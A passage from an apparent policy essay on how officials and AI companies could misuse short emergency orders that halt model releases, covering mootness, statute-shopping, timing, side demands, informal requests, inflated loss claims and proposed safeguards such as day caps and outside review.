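Government lawyers have used policy changes the same way in earlier export cases. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the State Department ended its policy of refusing export licences to an arms company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit then dismissed the company's appeal as moot, meaning nothing remained to decide, and cancelled the lower court's judgment. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, describes how the government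 raised mootness in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns before the judge could rule on an injunction.

Officials should withdraw an order they no longer need, so an early withdrawal is not evidence that they are evading court review. Courts can still hear a case if the order was too short to litigate and the same party can reasonably expect another, which is why Sloan's case could continue. Congress could also let courts review any emergency order as soon as it takes effect, even after officials withdraw it. But judges would then have to rule on little evidence, and officials would have less reason to end an order early if doing so no longer ended the lawsuit.

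### Choosing a law with little court review

When two laws might support the same order, an official can choose the one that makes the order harder to challenge. The U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, with two exceptions, from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and court review, so a company stopped under export law cannot use the APA to argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. It can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers, but those claims are usually harder to win. Legion argued that the June directive went beyond every law that could support it.

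Officials may have had reasons other than avoiding court review to use export law in June. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the main alternative, a law on emergency economic powers, bars controls on "informational materials", and that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the letter Commerce sent. The exemption from court review is also old, as a National Academies Press book describes a similar one in the export law of 1979.

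Congress could require every emergency AI order to carry the same right of review, whichever law officials cite. Judges would then have to handle secret intelligence and weigh decisions that affect foreign policy. Officials might also try to widen other exemptions. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice classifying trade matters as foreign affairs, which the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) partly exempts. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that courts would decide how far the exemption reached (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025).

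Officials can also restart a time limit by switching laws. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Within hours he imposed a new surcharge under another statute, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The second statute may well have allowed it, but a time limit on AI orders would fail if officials could restart it by citing a different law, so the limit would have to count the days under every law they use.

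### Timing an order for a launch or share sale

An official who wanted to damage a company could withhold a warning until just before a launch, when even a short stoppage costs a lot, then issue an order and defend it by saying it was brief.

In March 2018 the US committee that reviews foreign investment ordered the chip company Qualcomm to postpone its shareholder meeting by at least thirty days. The order came two days before shareholders were due to vote on directors nominated by Broadcom, a rival that was trying to buy Qualcomm. Trump blocked the takeover eight days later, so that vote never took place. Broadcom complained that Qualcomm had secretly asked the committee to step in. But the vote could have given Broadcom control of the board, so the committee also had an honest reason to act when it did.

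The government's order to Anthropic came three days after a launch, and Bove reported on 1 July that the company had recently filed papers for its share sale. Many outsiders can test a model only after its release, so warnings will tend to come around launches even if nobody times them that way.

A rule could require officials to record when they first received a warning and to explain any delay in acting on it. Complying would take time and might expose an informant. A ban on orders close to a launch would be worse, because a company could block an order against a dangerous model by announcing a release date.

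### Demanding unrelated concessions

An official can let a company's losses mount and then offer to lift the order in return for something that has little to do with the danger the order was meant to address. An order is more useful for bargaining when it is easier to withdraw. Nvidia, for example, was to pay 15 per cent of its H20 revenue in return for licences, although the payment did nothing to reduce any security risk from the chips.

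The commitments Anthropic made in June are harder to classify. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes them as security commitments, and reporting jailbreaks plainly concerns the danger that led to the order. The promise of computing capacity for government research is less closely related to that danger. Anthropic lists it alongside the others but does not call any of them a condition of release.

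A rule from American property law could block such demands. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public cross their land. The Supreme Court ruled that a condition must address the problem that would have justified refusing the permit, and in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) it added that the condition must be roughly proportionate to the development's impact. A similar rule for AI orders could delay deals that both sides want. A company losing $10 million a day may gladly promise more than the danger requires if it can reopen tomorrow, and would not want to wait a week for a reviewer to decide whether the promise was relevant.

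### Asking instead of ordering

If a company agrees to an informal request, there is no order to classify, limit or review. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The public got the model thirteen days after the limited release began.

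According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said that the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that companies alone decide when to release their models. By that account, OpenAI chose to delay. But HSF Kramer argues that the threat of export controls, which the government had just used against Anthropic, made refusing to cooperate risky. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not say what they were.

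A request usually fails the second condition in *Bennett v. Spear*, because refusing it has no legal consequences. Courts can sometimes look past a request's polite wording. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and thanked them for their cooperation, and police officers then visited them. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship.

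The law could require officials to log each request, and count its days towards the cap if they had mentioned a power to compel the company. But officials might then stop making useful requests. A phone call that leads to a fix within an hour does much less damage than an order. Japan Today quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that a functioning administration would simply have asked Anthropic for more tests or safeguards before release.

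### How companies can make an order look permanent

Companies can also misuse the label by exaggerating their losses. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion told the court each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion may have built its plans around the new model, but it dropped the case before anyone tested the claim.

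A government could discourage exaggeration by basing any compensation on forecasts the company gave its lenders before the order. It could also reduce the payment if an audit found a much smaller loss than the company had claimed. That reduction would sometimes punish an honest finance chief whose forecast was wrong.

Contracts are a subtler problem. A developer and its lender might agree that any government order lasting more than a day lets the lender demand full repayment. A certifier who reads the contract would conclude that even a two-day pause could bankrupt the company, so officials could not use the fast procedure, even if the lender privately intends to waive the clause.

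Company directors have used similar clauses to protect their own jobs. In 2013 the board of SandRidge Energy warned shareholders that replacing most of the directors could force the company to buy back $4.3 billion of its debt. In *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy*, a Delaware judge found that the board could have kept the clause from taking effect by approving the challengers, and had shown no good reason to refuse. The debt was trading above the buy-back price, so most lenders had little reason to demand repayment.

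A certifier could ignore any default that the order itself triggers but count one caused by a missed payment. But lenders could still enforce the default clause, so the law would also need to suspend it during the order. American bankruptcy law already voids many clauses that end a contract because one party has gone bankrupt, though not those in agreements to lend money. Lenders would probably respond by charging small developers more or requiring them to hold more cash.

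### Telling bad faith from bad judgement

Critics have not proved all their allegations about the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that the government targeted Anthropic because of their earlier dispute. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models and that Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but Rozenshtein does not choose between that speculation and the official account.

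A single order rarely shows why an official misjudged it. It helps to know whether she was told about the wider effects, whether she later corrected the order and whether she treated similar companies alike. Publishing the reasons for an order would provide some of this evidence. Just Security argues that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would resolve it and whether other models posed the same threat.

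A later audit can find patterns across many orders by comparing the damage that officials predicted with the damage that followed. Suppose officials make 20 predictions, and each is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that actual damage exceeds the prediction at least 18 times is

(190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = about 1 in 5,000.

An auditor who found this pattern could be fairly confident that the predictions were biased, provided that no shared cause, such as a market crash, had made all the losses worse. But she could not tell whether officials had lied or had repeatedly been too optimistic. With only three orders, all three losses would exceed their predictions one time in eight by luck alone, so audits would provide little evidence in the first few years.

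Auditors can use the same method on companies' claims. Both sides would have to give figures in advance, because a prediction of "limited disruption" is too vague to score.

### Five orders that pass and a total that fails

Suppose officials issue five consecutive 14-day orders over the same danger against a company that doubles in size every year. Each order stops all its growth, and the law allows a 5 per cent shortfall. The delay formula gives these losses:

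| Order | Days | Loss from this order alone | Loss so far | Under a 30-day cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–14 | 2.6% | 2.6% | Allowed |
| Second | 15–28 | 2.6% | 5.2% | Allowed |
| Third | 29–42 | 2.6% | 7.7% | Ends on day 30 |
| Fourth | 43–56 | 2.6% | 10.1% | Blocked |
| Fifth | 57–70 | 2.6% | 12.4% | Blocked |

A certifier who looks at each order separately approves all five, because the loss from each is measured against the company's already reduced position. Together they cause more than twice the permitted loss. A 30-day cap holds the loss to 5.5 per cent, slightly above the permitted 5 per cent, which a 27-day cap would meet.

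For a company with little cash, even a 30-day halt to training may be too long. The small developer in the certification example had 30 days left to raise money, so a halt of that length would use up all of them, and a 70-day halt would delay its model until 40 days after its cash ran out.

The cap would also have to count days across successive orders. Otherwise officials could lift an order on day 28, wait a day and issue another. A limit of 30 days in any 180, for example, would prevent this. Counting days separately for each danger would let officials respond to a new danger, but someone other than the issuing official should decide whether the danger is new.

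### How well the safeguards work

| Safeguard | Misuse it limits | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total days | Repeated renewals | Describe an old danger as a new one |
| Automatic expiry | Orders with no end date | Lift the order and reissue it |
| Effects test | Narrow wording | Shut down more than the order requires |
| Written reasons | Suspicious timing and unrelated demands | Use stock phrases or keep the reasons secret |
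| Outside review | Officials approving their own orders | Appoint a compliant reviewer |
| Later audit | Biased forecasts by either side | Make vague predictions |

Officials can avoid the cap by announcing new dangers unless there is outside review. The cap is still needed with outside review, because a cautious reviewer may keep approving another two weeks.

Rasser proposes a system that combines several of these safeguards. After a credible warning, an independent agency would conduct a 72-hour emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and published a written finding within 30 days. Rasser argues that reviewers could work quickly enough because they would be checking one specific claim against tests they had already run on the model.

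But the agency does not yet exist. Rasser would build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department with roughly 30 staff. The commerce secretary, who signed the June order, can dismiss the center's leaders, so the center could not currently provide outside review of a similar order.

Requiring officials to give written reasons is the least burdensome safeguard. Brennan complained that the SEC published only a notice when it suspended trading, and that Sloan had to file a freedom-of-information request to get even a heavily censored explanation. Officials who must protect a source could give the full reasons to the reviewer and publish a summary.

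### When a strict limit ends a justified order

A strict time limit could lead to the release of a dangerous model because investigators needed 40 days and the law allowed only 30. A company might even withhold records until the time ran out.

The main reply is that officials could still ask a court for a longer order, and would have 30 days to prepare the case before the cap took effect. In *SEC v. Sloan*, the SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence and are available only against wrongdoers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the SEC had sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it first suspended trading in the company's stock. But the objection has more force for AI, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. An AI statute would therefore have to let a court extend an order on evidence of danger alone.

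The law could also pause the order's time limit while a company withheld evidence, if the reviewer agreed that the company was withholding it. If officials applied for an extension in time but the court was not ready to rule, the order could continue for up to a week.

These exceptions would reduce the risk without removing it, because a judge may wrongly refuse an extension. Suppose one order in 100 concerns a real danger that needs more than 30 days, and judges wrongly end 5 per cent of those orders. If each mistake costs $10 billion, the cap costs an average of $5 million per order. Suppose also that without a cap officials would needlessly prolong a fifth of all orders, at $100 million each. The cap is then worth having, because it saves about $20 million per order. But if each mistake costs $100 billion, the cap costs $50 million per order and does more harm than good. For dangers on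 that scale, a missed deadline should lead to an immediate hearing while the order stays in force, even though this will stop some companies for longer than it should.
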